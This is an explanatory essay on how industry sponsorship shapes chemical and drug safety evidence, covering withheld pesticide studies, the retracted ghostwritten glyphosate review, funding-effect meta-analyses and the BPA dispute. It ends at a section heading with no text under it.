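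Both companies said they had followed the rules. Bayer said in its *Public Statement on Developmental Neurotoxicity Studies* that two of its three studies had finished after it applied for EU approval, and that it had told European authorities about the third. It also argued that none of the three could have changed the assessment. That claim is hard to reconcile with what happened to ethoprophos. But Bayer had sold ethoprophos and another of the three pesticides to AMVAC in 2010, and says it passed on all the studies. AMVAC filed the 2016 applications that left them out, so Bayer may not be to blame for those omissions.

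The European Commission considered that Bayer and Syngenta had breached their legal obligations, according to Chemistry World's *Finding the line between commercially sensitive information and public and environmental protection*.

The 26% figure covers only one kind of test, and Mie and Rudén could not establish why companies had left the studies out. Their method also cannot detect a study that a company withheld from both European and American regulators. Still, the two academics found nine missing studies mostly by comparing documents that regulators already had, which suggests that the regulators could have found them too.

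### Why two agencies disagreed about glyphosate

Glyphosate is the world's most widely used weedkiller. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified it as probably carcinogenic to humans. EPA has repeatedly concluded that it is not likely to cause cancer.

In 2019 Charles Benbrook, an agricultural economist, compared the evidence that EPA and IARC had used on whether glyphosate damages DNA, which is one way a chemical can cause cancer. EPA relied mostly on unpublished tests that manufacturers had commissioned, and only about 1% of those found damage. IARC relied mostly on published studies, and 83 of 118 tests, or 70%, found damage. Benbrook has been an expert witness for people suing Monsanto, the company that developed Roundup, but he took his counts from the agencies' own tables.

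The two sets of tests differed in more than who paid for them, so the difference in their results does not by itself show that the companies hid the danger. EPA looked mainly at tests of pure glyphosate, while IARC gave a lot of weight to tests of the commercial mixtures. Journals prefer papers that find an effect, so published studies probably overstate how often DNA damage occurs. The agencies also had different tasks. IARC asks whether a substance can cause cancer at all, while EPA asks whether it is likely to do so at the doses people get.

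Outside scientists could have tested these explanations if they had been able to read the company reports. IARC considers only publicly available evidence, so it could not give much weight to studies it could not examine.

Mie and Rudén (2022), in *What you don't know can still hurt you*, reported that Syngenta had sponsored a developmental neurotoxicity study of one form of glyphosate in 2001 and that the EU authorities had never received it. EPA's reviewers had found that this form changed how much the rat pups moved. The finding may not apply to today's products, since companies no longer sell that form and the EU had regulated it separately.

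### The review that Monsanto helped to write

Scientists who cannot see the original studies often rely on a published review. In 2000 Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro published one in *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology*. It concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to people under expected conditions of use, and it became one of the most cited papers on glyphosate, with more than 1,200 citations.

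A 2000 review of glyphosate acknowledged "significant contributions" from Monsanto scientists but did not list any of them as authors. A lawsuit made internal Monsanto emails public in 2017. Undark's *Christopher Borgert on an Infamous Glyphosate Paper* (2026) quotes one in which an employee proposed saving money on another paper by having the company write it, after which the outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names, so to speak". The employee added that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review the same way.

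Nothing happened to the paper for another eight years. In July 2025 two academics, Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes, asked the journal to retract it, and Martin van den Berg, one of its editors-in-chief, retracted it late that year. Common Dreams' *Journal Finally Retracts Roundup Cancer Study Reliant on Monsanto Research and Ghostwriting* quotes his notice. Monsanto employees had apparently helped write the article, and Monsanto may have paid the authors, who disclosed neither. The conclusions about cancer relied entirely on unpublished Monsanto studies, although other long-term studies already existed. Van den Berg asked Williams, the only surviving author, for an explanation and got no reply.

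Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, said that Monsanto's part in the paper "did not rise to the level of authorship" and that the authors had disclosed it properly.

In 2026, 66 toxicologists and other scientists called on the journal to reverse the retraction. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, argued that van den Berg had found no fraud or scientific error. They said that Monsanto could not have shared the missing studies because they belonged to its competitors, and that the retracted paper had mentioned this limit. Later reviewers who saw those studies reached similar conclusions. Williams's employer, New York Medical College, looked into the ghostwriting claim in 2017 and found no support for it.

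Ten of the 66 disclosed relevant work or legal involvement in the previous five years, and Borgert's clients have included Monsanto and Bayer. The editorial in turn objected that Kaurov and Oreskes had funding from the Rockefeller Family Fund, which it linked to campaigns against industry. In July 2026, Borgert and colleagues published a correction that removed one news article from their references because the citation details were wrong, but left their argument unchanged.

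They are right that van den Berg did not identify a mistake in the toxicology, but their case on authorship is weaker. When Undark asked Borgert about the email, he questioned whether it should be taken literally, but said that if it was accurate, the Monsanto scientists probably should have been authors.

The point about competitors' data gives the authors an innocent reason for leaving out the studies. But it also means that a review many people took to be a comprehensive account of glyphosate's safety covered only the company studies that one manufacturer could supply, and readers could not look those studies up.

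### What the retraction says about glyphosate's safety

The retraction does not show that glyphosate causes cancer. Van den Berg took no position on that, and withdrawing a review does not change the results of the experiments it summarised. Regulators have the original reports and 25 more years of research. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses pesticides for the EU, had already said in 2017 that ghostwriting would not have changed its conclusions.

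Monsanto's contribution to the 2000 review meant that people had less independent support for glyphosate's safety than they thought. A reader who saw the company's own assessment and then the review might have counted them as two separate opinions. In Science Media Centre's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years*, Kaurov says that New Zealand's public health service cited the review in official guidance in 2024, seven years after the emails came out. The toxicologist Ian Shaw adds that a 2016 report for New Zealand's environmental regulator also cited it. Melanie Kah, an environmental scientist, thought the retraction would have little effect on current decisions because there are hundreds of other studies.

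EPA may have had a similar problem with an influential 2013 paper on glyphosate. SEJ's *EPA Relied on Roundup Study After Learning Monsanto Was a “Ghost Writer”* (2026), which summarizes a *Mother Jones* investigation, describes an internal memo showing that the agency had known for nearly a decade that Monsanto ghostwrote the paper. EPA kept relying on it without telling the public. An agency that has the underlying studies can check a ghostwritten paper against them, but the public had no way to know that this one needed checking.

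In November 2026, NIEHS scientists released reviews of the animal and human evidence on glyphosate and cancer. Truthout's *New Research Bolsters Evidence That Glyphosate Herbicide Can Cause Cancer* quotes their conclusion that glyphosate "may be a human carcinogen", though the effects were generally small and did not appear in every study. The science blogger Health Nerd (2026) replied in *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn’t Cause Cancer* that the two human studies NIEHS rated most highly found no link with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, the cancer that most of the debate is about.

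Government scientists can face the same limits on access to safety data as everyone else. NIEHS reviewed glyphosate's effects on sperm in animals without the unpublished studies that companies submit to register pesticides, according to Ji in *HHS-Ordered Study Find Glyphosate Harms Sperm Health in Animals*, from a newsletter critical of glyphosate. EPA holds such studies.

EPA and NIEHS may soon share more information about glyphosate. According to National Law Review's *EPA and HHS Announce New Scientific Partnership to Strengthen Glyphosate Review* (2026), the September agreement between EPA and HHS, NIEHS's parent department, will cover glyphosate itself and the commercial mixtures that contain it, including their surfactants. EPA planned to publish a new assessment of the health risks by the end of the year.

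### The EU's 2019 reform

Public anger over glyphosate helped persuade the EU to adopt Regulation 2019/1381. The regulation took effect in March 2021 and applies to pesticides and other products that EFSA assesses.

Companies must now notify EFSA of a safety study before it starts. If a company then omits the study from its application without a good reason, EFSA can treat the application as invalid. This makes it much harder for a company to leave out a study because it dislikes the result. EFSA also publishes the studies that support an application, apart from the parts it accepts as confidential, so outside scientists can read them while the assessment is still under way.

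The regulation also lets the European Commission, in exceptional cases of serious controversy or conflicting results, ask EFSA to commission EU-funded studies to verify the evidence. It is unclear whether the Commission has ever used this power. Even if it seldom does, a company may be more careful if it knows others could repeat its experiment.

The notification requirement does not cover studies that began before March 2021, and Mie and Rudén expect those studies to make up most of the evidence for years. Of the 318 conventional pesticide ingredients approved in the EU when they wrote, only four had first been approved in the previous five years. Companies generally resubmit existing studies when an older approval comes up for renewal.

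Mie and Rudén suggest finding the older studies through Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) inspections. Government inspectors can already ask laboratories for lists of the studies done there, and regulators could compare those lists with the companies' applications. They also want penalties for companies that withhold studies. In 2012 the drug maker GlaxoSmithKline accepted a fine of about $243 million for failing to give the FDA some safety data on Avandia, a diabetes drug. Mie and Rudén knew of no case in which a pesticide company had faced a penalty for withholding an older study from the EU.

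### Protecting trade secrets

Companies have good reasons to keep some information secret. A full cancer study costs millions of dollars, and a rival that could submit the published study with its own application would avoid that cost. A rival that knew the full recipe could copy the product. If companies could not protect their data at all, they would have less reason to do research beyond the minimum.

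The law can let scientists read a study without letting competitors use it. Under the EU regulation, companies keep exclusive rights over their data after EFSA publishes it. They can also ask EFSA to keep manufacturing methods confidential. They have a much weaker case for hiding test results, since a competitor would learn little about how to make a chemical from the number of rats that developed tumours.

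Recipes are a harder case because they have commercial value and also matter for safety. Benbrook and colleagues report that hundreds of glyphosate products are on sale in the United States, sometimes with the same or nearly the same contents under different names. Regulators could give the recipes to researchers who sign a confidentiality agreement. The researchers could then test the ingredients separately without publishing the recipe, although they might be unable to report everything they found.

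### When disclosure rules shut out good evidence

Rules that require open data can also be used to attack research that industry dislikes. In the 1990s, EPA was preparing tighter limits on fine particles in the air. Some of the main evidence came from Harvard's Six Cities studies, which linked particles to higher death rates. Companies that would have to cut their emissions demanded the raw data. The researchers had promised to keep participants' medical information private. They were willing to share it with other scientists who would protect it, but not to release it publicly.

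*Mandating the Release of Health Research Data* (Thurston, 1998) describes a 1997 proposal by a member of Congress to make government-funded researchers release their raw data within 90 days of first reporting their results. The proposal made an exception where disclosure would harm commercial interests, so it would have exposed public research while still protecting companies. It failed by 34 votes to 19.

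Others had already checked the Harvard team's work. A federal research-integrity office had investigated claims of serious errors in the data and rejected them. The Health Effects Institute, which the car industry and the government fund equally, had commissioned a re-analysis of the team's research on daily deaths and particle pollution. The results closely matched the original ones.

The idea returned in 2018, when EPA proposed to base major regulations only on studies whose underlying data others could check. Supporters said this would end "secret science". *The National Academies Illustrates the More Nuanced Value of Transparency in Science* (Reed, 2019), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argued that the proposal would exclude important public health research. Researchers cannot publish many people's medical records for privacy reasons, and they cannot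 ethically expose a town to pollution again to check a result. The proposal drew about 590,000 public comments. EPA issued a softer version in January 2021, but a federal court threw it out within a month.

Supporters of the rule reasonably argued that regulations costing billions of dollars should rest on evidence that someone else has checked. But the Harvard data passed such a check without being made public, because the researchers gave it to outsiders who agreed to keep it confidential. The medical privacy objection to publishing raw data does not apply to companies' animal studies.

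## Whether the sponsor of a study affects its result

A scientist who has every measurement from a company's rat study can check the company's calculations, but the company chose the rats, the doses and the organs to examine. Comparing many studies is one way to look for the influence of these choices. If industry-funded studies of a product favour it more often than other studies do, there is a funding effect, a statistical association between who sponsored a study and what it found or concluded.

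Fraud can produce a funding effect. *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices* (Myers, vom Saal and colleagues, 2008) recounts the case of Industrial Bio-Test, once one of the largest private testing laboratories in the United States. EPA told 235 chemical companies to re-examine more than 4,000 of the laboratory's tests, and in 1983 three men from the laboratory went to prison for doctoring data. Careless work can also produce a funding effect if the mistakes tend to favour the sponsor, and so can selective publication, as when companies kept unfavourable antidepressant trials out of the journals. But a funding effect can appear even if every study is honest, competent and published, because the sponsor decides what to study and how.

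### Where a sponsor can tilt a study

Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists the stages at which a sponsor can influence a drug trial, from the framing of the question to "spin" in the write-up. Sponsors can influence safety studies at most of the same stages.

A sponsor's choice of question can mislead people even if every answer is right. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a survey of research projects sponsored by the food industry. About 40% of them looked at lack of exercise as a cause of ill health, and 10% looked at highly processed food. The same article cites a 2006 overview of drug trials, in which most industry-funded trials compared the company's drug with a placebo, with another of its own drugs or with a different dose of the same drug. Such a trial can't show that a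 rival's drug is better. If the sponsor includes a rival's drug, it can give that drug at a low dose to make its own look more effective, or at a high dose to make its own seem to have fewer side effects.

In animal studies, the sponsor can keep the top dose low, as in the cyclobutrifluram rat study. The choice of animal also matters, because a rat that hardly responds to hormones will make a hormone-like chemical look harmless. *Large effects from small exposures. II. The importance of positive controls* (vom Saal and Welshons, 2005) argues that these studies need a positive control, a group of animals given a substance known to cause the effect. If those animals show no effect, the experiment probably couldn't have detected one in the other animals either.

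A laboratory finds only the effects it measures, so a study that only weighs organs will miss a change in behaviour. The statistics also involve choices. Pups from the same litter resemble each other, so a researcher who counts six siblings as six separate results will overstate the evidence. Whoever writes the paper can also make a weak result sound stronger than it is.

None of this has to be deliberate. A company may use a familiar strain of rat simply because it has decades of data on that strain. One good reason to have test guidelines is that they take some of these choices away from the sponsor.

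### A model in which the sponsor hides nothing

In 2011 the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published a model of how someone can persuade a decision-maker without lying or concealing anything. Their main example was a prosecutor and a judge, but the model applies equally well to a company and a regulator.

Suppose companies bring 100 products to a regulator. Everyone knows that 30 are safe and 70 are unsafe, but not which ones. The regulator approves a product only if it is at least 50% likely to be safe. Without evidence, each product is 30% likely to be safe, so the regulator would reject them all. With a perfect test, it would approve the 30 safe ones.

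The companies can get more approvals with a worse test. They choose one that passes all 30 safe products and 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. The regulator knows exactly how the test works and sees all the results, but it still approves all 60 products that pass, because each has a 50% chance of being safe, which just meets the standard. If the companies made the test any weaker, that chance would fall below 50% and the regulator would reject everything again.

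The research has not helped the regulator, which would have rejected 30 safe products without it and now approves 30 unsafe ones instead. A 50% standard implies that the two kinds of mistake are equally bad.

Suppose the regulator runs its own test on the 60 products that passed. This test also passes every safe product and catches half of the unsafe ones. That leaves 30 safe products and 15 unsafe ones, so the chance that a product passing both tests is safe rises to two thirds.

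This improvement depends on the companies not changing their test. If they know about the second test, they can switch to a laxer first test that passes 60 of the 70 unsafe products. The regulator will catch 30 of those and approve the other 30, along with the 30 safe products, which is the same result as without the second test. To keep the benefit, the regulator would have to control the design of the companies' test, as regulators do with guideline studies, or demand better odds than 50%.

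The model also assumes that companies can adjust the test's error rate as they please, must report every result, and want every product approved. It assumes that the regulator knows the error rate and the share of products that are safe. Real regulators know less, so a real company could mislead them more. But a company that might have to recall a product or pay the people it harms has some reason to want an accurate test. The 30% is an illustration, not an estimate for any industry.

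### The funding effect in drug trials

The best evidence of a funding effect comes from medicine, where most published trials name their sponsor. In a review for Cochrane, an international organisation that assesses medical evidence, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) pooled papers that had compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Their review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, includes 75 papers that together compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

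The main results are risk ratios. A ratio of 1.27 for favourable results means that if 50 out of 100 studies without industry sponsorship favoured the product, about 64 out of 100 industry-sponsored studies would.

| Industry-sponsored studies compared with others | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
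| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

Poor methods don't seem to explain the difference. The industry-sponsored studies randomly assigned patients to treatments and tracked them afterwards about as well as the other studies did. They were better at blinding, which keeps people from knowing who got which treatment. Lundh and colleagues also found no difference in how often studies left out some planned outcomes. They concluded that there is an industry bias that standard quality checks miss.

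Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, told Medical Xpress that it provided "definitive evidence" that industry funding biases drug studies. Her claim is stronger than the review's own grading of the evidence, which is moderate for results and low for conclusions. Part of the gap could also have a more innocent explanation, because companies drop many drugs early and the ones they take into large trials may be better than average. Comparing a drug with a placebo also makes a favourable result more likely than comparing it with a good rival, and the quality checks do not count that as a flaw.

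The table's estimate for harms is the most relevant to a safety regulator, but it is also the weakest. It is based on only four papers, and the true ratio could plausibly be well below one or close to three. In August 2026, Cochrane still listed the 2017 version of the review. The searches for that version ended in mid-2015, so it provides no evidence on whether the rules on registering trials have since narrowed the gap.

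### Sponsors who want different answers

If funding affects results, sponsors with opposite interests should get opposite results. Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero (2016), in *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship*, tested this on 31 published reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect people's weight. All four reviews funded by the sweetener industry reached conclusions favourable to sweeteners, and all four funded by sugar and water companies reached unfavourable ones. Of the 23 reviews without industry sponsors, 15 were favourable. The numbers are small, and Mandrioli and colleagues counted "inconclusive" as favourable, but differences in quality alone seem unlikely to explain this pattern, since most of the reviews had similar weaknesses.

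Research on other drinks shows a similar pattern. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. None of the 16 experiments sponsored only by industry had an unfavourable outcome, compared with seven of the 19 with mixed funding or no industry funding.

In animal studies of statins, a group of cholesterol-lowering drugs, industry funding was associated with smaller reported benefits. Krauth, Anglemyer and colleagues (2014), in *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, pooled 49 studies of whether statins reduce the build-up of fatty deposits in animals' arteries. The average benefit was 1.99 standard deviations in studies without industry money and 0.73 in studies with it. Of the 63 studies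 the team found, industry alone had paid for three and had shared the cost of 16.

Krauth and colleagues suggest that a company's incentives change as a drug gets closer to the market. Before trials in people, the company has to decide whether to spend a lot of money on the drug, which it will waste if the animal results were too optimistic. Once the trials are under way, a good result helps it get approval. The same reasoning would apply to safety. A company choosing between compounds to develop wants to know which are toxic, but it has much less reason to look for harm once it has applied for a licence.

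This explanation makes sense for new drugs, but it fits the statin data less well. The studies appeared between 1991 and 2012, and simvastatin, the statin they tested most often, was on sale for nearly all of that time. Academic researchers may instead have overestimated the benefit. Journals prefer striking results, and about half of the 63 papers did not report randomising the animals. However, the gap remained among studies that reported blinding, so careless methods are not an obvious explanation either.

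The industry-funded papers presented their results more favourably. Eighteen of 19 drew conclusions that favoured the statin, compared with 21 of 28 papers with other sponsors, although this difference could be due to chance.

### Counting bisphenol A studies by funder

Manufacturers use bisphenol A (BPA) to make hard plastics and the linings of food cans, and small amounts of it get into food. Scientists have known since 1936 that it imitates oestrogen, a sex hormone. In the 1980s the EPA calculated a safe daily dose from animal studies that used very large amounts. Even the lowest dose in those studies, 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, harmed the animals, so the EPA divided it by 1,000 to get 50 micrograms per kilogram.

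In 1997 the laboratory of Frederick vom Saal, a biologist at the University of Missouri, reported effects at even lower doses. Pregnant mice ate 2 or 20 micrograms per kilogram a day, and their male offspring had prostates about a third larger than normal as adults. Hengstler, Foth and colleagues (2011) later pointed out in *Critical evaluation of key evidence on the human health hazards* that each group had only seven mice.

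Many other laboratories then tested low doses. By the end of 2004 there were 115 published animal studies, and vom Saal and Claude Hughes went through them in *An extensive new literature concerning low-dose effects of bisphenol A* (2005). The exact count by funder is in a magazine article, vom Saal (2005), in *Low-dose BPA*:

| Who paid | Studies | Found an effect at low doses |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 104 | 94 (90%) |
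| Industry | 11 | 0 |

"Low" meant anything below the old 50-milligram dose, which means many of the animals got much more than people do. But 31 of the studies reported effects at doses below the 50 micrograms that EPA considered safe.

The American Plastics Council, an industry group, had paid the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis for a review that reached the opposite conclusion. In *Bisphenol A*, vom Saal and Hughes (2006) complained that the review considered only 19 studies and came out two and a half years after it was written. Hughes had co-written the Harvard review.

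Chance can't explain why all 11 industry studies found no effect. If they had been as likely to find one as the government studies, the odds of that result would be far below one in a billion. But industry and government mostly funded different kinds of study, so the count alone isn't enough to tell whether the difference came from the funding or the methods.

### The argument over guideline studies

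Industry funded the two GLP studies, one in rats and one in mice, that did most to persuade the FDA and EFSA that BPA was safe. Both studies also followed official test guidelines. Myers and colleagues argued that they were bad experiments, and that careful records of a bad experiment have little value.

The critics said the rats were a strain that barely responds to oestrogen. It took at least 50 micrograms per kilogram a day of the hormone used in contraceptive pills to affect them, more than 100 times what a woman on the pill takes. In the mouse study, the positive control group responded, but it had received a very large dose of oestrogen. The untreated mice had prostates more than 70% heavier than other laboratories had reported, so the critics suspected that technicians had also weighed some surrounding tissue. The studies also left out many of the effects that worried academics, such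 as changes in behaviour.

Tyl, who had directed both studies, replied to each of these points in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation* (2009). She wrote that government scientists had detected effects of oestrogen in the same type of rat. Her mice had eaten the hormone with their food, which takes a higher dose than injecting it, and some effects had appeared at a tenth of the positive-control dose. Prostates also grow with age, she wrote, and her weights were within the published range for older mice. She suggested that vom Saal's mice were the ones with unusual prostates, because his laboratory had housed males together for months and the dominant male in a shared cage develops larger sex organs than the others.

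Tyl argued more broadly that exploratory research and guideline studies serve different purposes. Scientists use exploratory research to look for unknown hazards, often in short experiments on a few animals, and guideline studies to check for recognised kinds of harm at several doses and by the route through which people are exposed. Tyl used about 30 animals of each sex per group in each generation. Nearly all the newer measurements in the guidelines came from exploratory research, but other scientists had to show that they were reliable before they were added.

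How BPA enters the body matters because the gut and liver convert more than 95% of a swallowed dose into an inactive form before it reaches the rest of the body. Injected BPA bypasses this process, so studies that used injections may be of little use for judging the effects of BPA in food.

Tyl also had evidence that funding was not the whole explanation. Japan's health ministry had paid for a guideline study in rats, with doses from 0.2 to 200 micrograms and extra tests of behaviour, which also found no effects. That is only one study, but the count by funder lacked this kind of comparison. Her weakest point was the rat study, which had no positive control group of its own, so she relied on a separate experiment with rats from the same supplier.

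The two sides disagreed about whether anyone had repeated the original prostate result. Two teams had tried with more mice and found no enlargement. Myers and colleagues dismissed these studies because the positive control, a potent synthetic oestrogen, had not worked, and a government panel refused to use them for the same reason. Tyl replied that vom Saal himself had recommended the dose of oestrogen. Vom Saal and Welshons cited another laboratory that had confirmed the effect. Vom Saal's laboratory later closed its colony of mice, so nobody can now repeat the experiment exactly.

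In 2011, a committee of the German Society of Toxicology (Hengstler and colleagues) agreed with Tyl, calling it "naive" to attribute the difference to funding. A study that measures many outcomes will often find an effect by chance. At the usual 5% significance threshold, 90% of studies of a harmless chemical would report at least one effect if each measured about 45 unrelated outcomes. If journals rejected studies that found nothing, fewer outcomes per study would produce the same percentage among published studies.

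The committee was right that counting positive studies is a poor way to decide whether a chemical is harmful, but it did not show that luck and selective publication could account for all 94 studies. Two of its nine authors worked for drug companies, and one of those companies was part of Bayer, which made BPA at the time.

Regulators' own rules tend to exclude exploratory work. A recent review, *Impact of Bisphenol A and its alternatives on oocyte health*, reports that between 2009 and 2013 the FDA assessed eight of the animal studies the review covers. All eight reported harm, and the FDA set aside seven, for reasons such as unclear methods, too few doses or too few animals. These are reasonable objections to a small study, but if a regulator applies them to every small study, it will disregard an effect that only academics look for until someone pays for a large study.

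### CLARITY-BPA

The US government tried to settle the argument with CLARITY-BPA, a programme run jointly by the FDA, NIEHS and the National Toxicology Program, which tests chemicals for the government. *NIEHS/FDA CLARITY-BPA research program update* (Heindel, Newbold and colleagues, 2015) describes the programme's design.

An FDA laboratory did a two-year "core study" in rats that followed GLP and used standard guideline measurements. NIEHS also funded 13 university projects to look for other effects, such as changes in the brain. FDA scientists checked that the projects were feasible but had no other say in which ones NIEHS chose. The university researchers received live animals, tissue or blood from littermates of the core study's rats, without knowing which animals had received BPA. Differences in feed, housing or strain could therefore no longer explain why academics and regulators got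 different results.

Laboratory staff gave BPA by tube every day, first to pregnant rats and then to their pups. The five doses ranged from 2.5 to 25,000 micrograms per kilogram of body weight, while the FDA estimated that people got less than 1 microgram per kilogram. Some pups stopped getting BPA at weaning, to show whether early exposure alone does lasting damage. Two more groups received the estrogen used in contraceptive pills as a positive control.

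The university researchers chose doses of 0.05 and 0.5 micrograms for those two groups. In an earlier 90-day study, 0.5 micrograms had clearly affected females, but most of the effects on males had appeared only at 5 micrograms. The programme therefore had a weaker check on effects on the male prostate, which had started the dispute.

The National Toxicology Program released a draft of the core study in 2018 and a compendium of the whole programme's findings in 2021. *Determining a NOAEL for the consortium linking academic and regulatory insights* (Badding, Aly and Sondenheimer, 2025) quotes the core study's conclusions. Treated and untreated rats showed scattered differences below the top dose, but these did not increase with the dose or form a consistent pattern. At the top dose of 25,000 micrograms, BPA may have caused some changes in the females' reproductive organs and the males' pituitary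 glands. The higher dose of the contraceptive hormone had clear effects in females.

Academics from the programme, by contrast, reviewed eight of the university studies and reported harm at the lowest dose, 2.5 micrograms, in organs including the brain, heart, ovaries and prostate. *European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority* adds that some measurements in the core study also changed at that dose.

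The sides still disagreed partly because they had measured different things. Standard measurements can miss a subtle change in the brain, so the core study did not directly contradict most of the academic findings. The findings seemed to overlap only in the ovary, but Badding and colleagues point out that the details differed. The university researchers found fewer follicles, the structures that contain eggs, while the core study found lighter ovaries and more cysts, and only at the top dose.

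They also disagreed about what a real effect looks like. Toxicologists usually expect more of a chemical to do more harm, so they distrust an effect that appears at 2.5 micrograms and disappears at 250. Vom Saal argued that hormones often behave this way. In one experiment, rat pituitary cells responded most strongly to BPA at 230 parts per trillion, and about half as strongly at ten times that concentration. Badding and colleagues reply that the core study measured several hundred things, so a few isolated differences should be expected by chance. *Scientific discrepancies in European regulatory proposals on endocrine disruptors* makes a similar point and notes that the positive control worked while low doses of BPA had no consistent effect.

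The official reports did not name a dose that caused no harm. Badding and colleagues, funded by the American Chemistry Council, concluded that none of the changes counted as harmful and proposed 25,000 micrograms as a harmless dose. One of them works for Covestro, a plastics manufacturer. The dose they proposed is 10,000 times the dose at which the academics reported harm, although both groups were interpreting the same programme.

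### European and American rules on BPA

In 2023 EFSA cut the amount of BPA it considers safe to eat by a factor of 20,000, to 0.2 nanograms per kilogram of body weight a day. It considered the CLARITY-BPA data but based the cut mainly on changes in a type of immune cell in mice. The European Medicines Agency, which regulates drugs for the EU, objected and cited CLARITY-BPA as evidence that BPA did not affect those cells. *European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority* points out that none of the CLARITY-BPA laboratories had measured those cells.

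The European Commission followed EFSA and banned BPA in materials that touch food in December 2024, with some exceptions. The transition period for most products ended in July 2026.

US rules are much looser. The FDA stopped authorising BPA in baby bottles in 2012 and in infant formula packaging in 2013, only because manufacturers had already abandoned those uses. It has allowed BPA in most other food packaging. Badding and colleagues report that North American, Australian and Asian regulators are among those that consider current exposure safe. The EPA does not regulate food packaging, but its 50-microgram safe dose from the 1980s is 250,000 times EFSA's new limit.

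### What a correlation can show

CLARITY-BPA had no industry sponsor, yet its guideline study and its academic studies still supported different conclusions. So at least part of the original gap between industry and government results probably came from the type of study. That doesn't clear the industry, because companies had paid for the type less likely to find a problem. Regulators preferred such studies, which gave companies little reason to pay for any other.

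A funding effect also can't show which group of studies is closer to the truth. Researchers without industry money have interests too, although people often treat their studies as neutral. A scientist who has discovered a hazard gains if it is real, and an academic who finds nothing may struggle to publish. In *Credibility of Scientists* (2006), Jennifer Sass, a scientist at the environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council, defended studies of the funding effect against two critics from the chemical industry. She said that neither she nor her funders had a financial stake in the outcome, but she acknowledged a bias towards rules that protect health.

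Research on BPA in people may roughly illustrate this kind of bias. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects* examined 169 publications, none of which had only commercial funding. Of the 123 with classifiable results, 40 reported statistically significant evidence of harm, 36 did not and 47 were mixed. Yet 92 of the 169 concluded that BPA was harmful, and only 28 concluded that it was not. The second set of numbers includes review articles, so the comparison isn't exact, but the conclusions seem to lean further towards harm than the results do. The Cochrane review found the same fault in industry-sponsored drug trials, but in the opposite direction.

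The research on funding effects may have its own biases. Bero is an author of the Cochrane review, the sweetener study and the statin study, so much of this evidence comes from one circle of researchers. To their credit, they published the statin result, which went against what they had found in drug trials.

These biases don't cancel out. A company always wants reassuring results about its own product, while an academic mostly wants an interesting result, which in toxicology usually means a harmful effect. A regulator that averages the two has no particular reason to think the answer is right. It would learn more by checking whether the positive control worked, whether the researchers chose their main measurement in advance and whether a laboratory with no stake in the answer can get the same result.

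## What makes research independent when industry helps to pay

A laboratory with no stake in the answer still needs money, and companies often have the most. Whether its research is independent depends on who controls the question, the work, the data and the publication. Funding matters mainly because the funder so often gets control of all four. Studies of the funding effect sort research by sponsor, which can make "independent" seem to mean only "not industry-funded".

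### Five kinds of control

Five questions help to show how independent a study is:

- Who pays?
- Who chooses the question?
- Who does the work?
- Who holds the data or the product?
- Who decides on publication?

In the cyclobutrifluram case, Syngenta paid for the studies, supplied the chemical and submitted the reports, although official guidelines limited its choice of questions. A public institute paid for the Avastin and Lucentis trial, and Genentech controlled very little of it. Both drugs were already on sale, so the company could not have stopped the comparison by refusing to take part.

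Adding up the answers to get a score would be a mistake, because a company that controls only publication can suppress a study that was independent in every other way, and a company that controls only the product can prevent the study from being done.

A sponsor with no power over a current study can still influence researchers over time, because it may decide whether to fund their next one. This gives them a reason to keep the sponsor happy.

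### Independence is not the same as quality

A laboratory's independence does not determine the quality of its work. The industry-sponsored trials in the Cochrane review, for example, were better blinded than the others.

The people who know most about a product usually work for its maker, or used to, so a regulator that insists on scientists with no industry ties may get scientists who know less about the product.

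Disclosing a conflict of interest makes readers aware of it but doesn't remove it. If the 2000 review of glyphosate had listed Monsanto's scientists as authors, readers could have taken their involvement into account, but the scientists would still have helped to write it.

### Two invented laboratories

Suppose a law makes every manufacturer of electric scooters pay 0.5% of its sales each year into a fund for a battery-safety laboratory, whether or not it likes the laboratory's reports. The laboratory's scientists decide what to study, buy scooters in ordinary shops, overheat the batteries until some catch fire, and publish all their results.

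Suppose taxpayers provide the whole budget of a software-safety laboratory. The software it studies runs only on the developer's computers, and the developer gives the scientists access under a voluntary agreement that it can end at any time. The scientists find a serious fault. If they publish, they may lose access and be unable to check whether the developer has fixed the fault or to test the next version. Even if the developer never threatens them, they may soften the report, delay it or choose a less awkward question next time.

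The scooter laboratory is probably more independent than the software laboratory, even though industry funds the first and government funds the second. The scooter manufacturers only pay, and the law decides how much. The software developer pays nothing, but it holds the product, which gives it some influence over the research questions and publication.

The details could reverse this. The manufacturers might lobby for a lower levy or win seats on the committee that picks the projects. The software laboratory would be in a much stronger position if the law gave it the right to test the product. Ministers also have some influence over any laboratory that depends on a state budget, and they may want the developer to invest in their country.

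### Three arrangements in use

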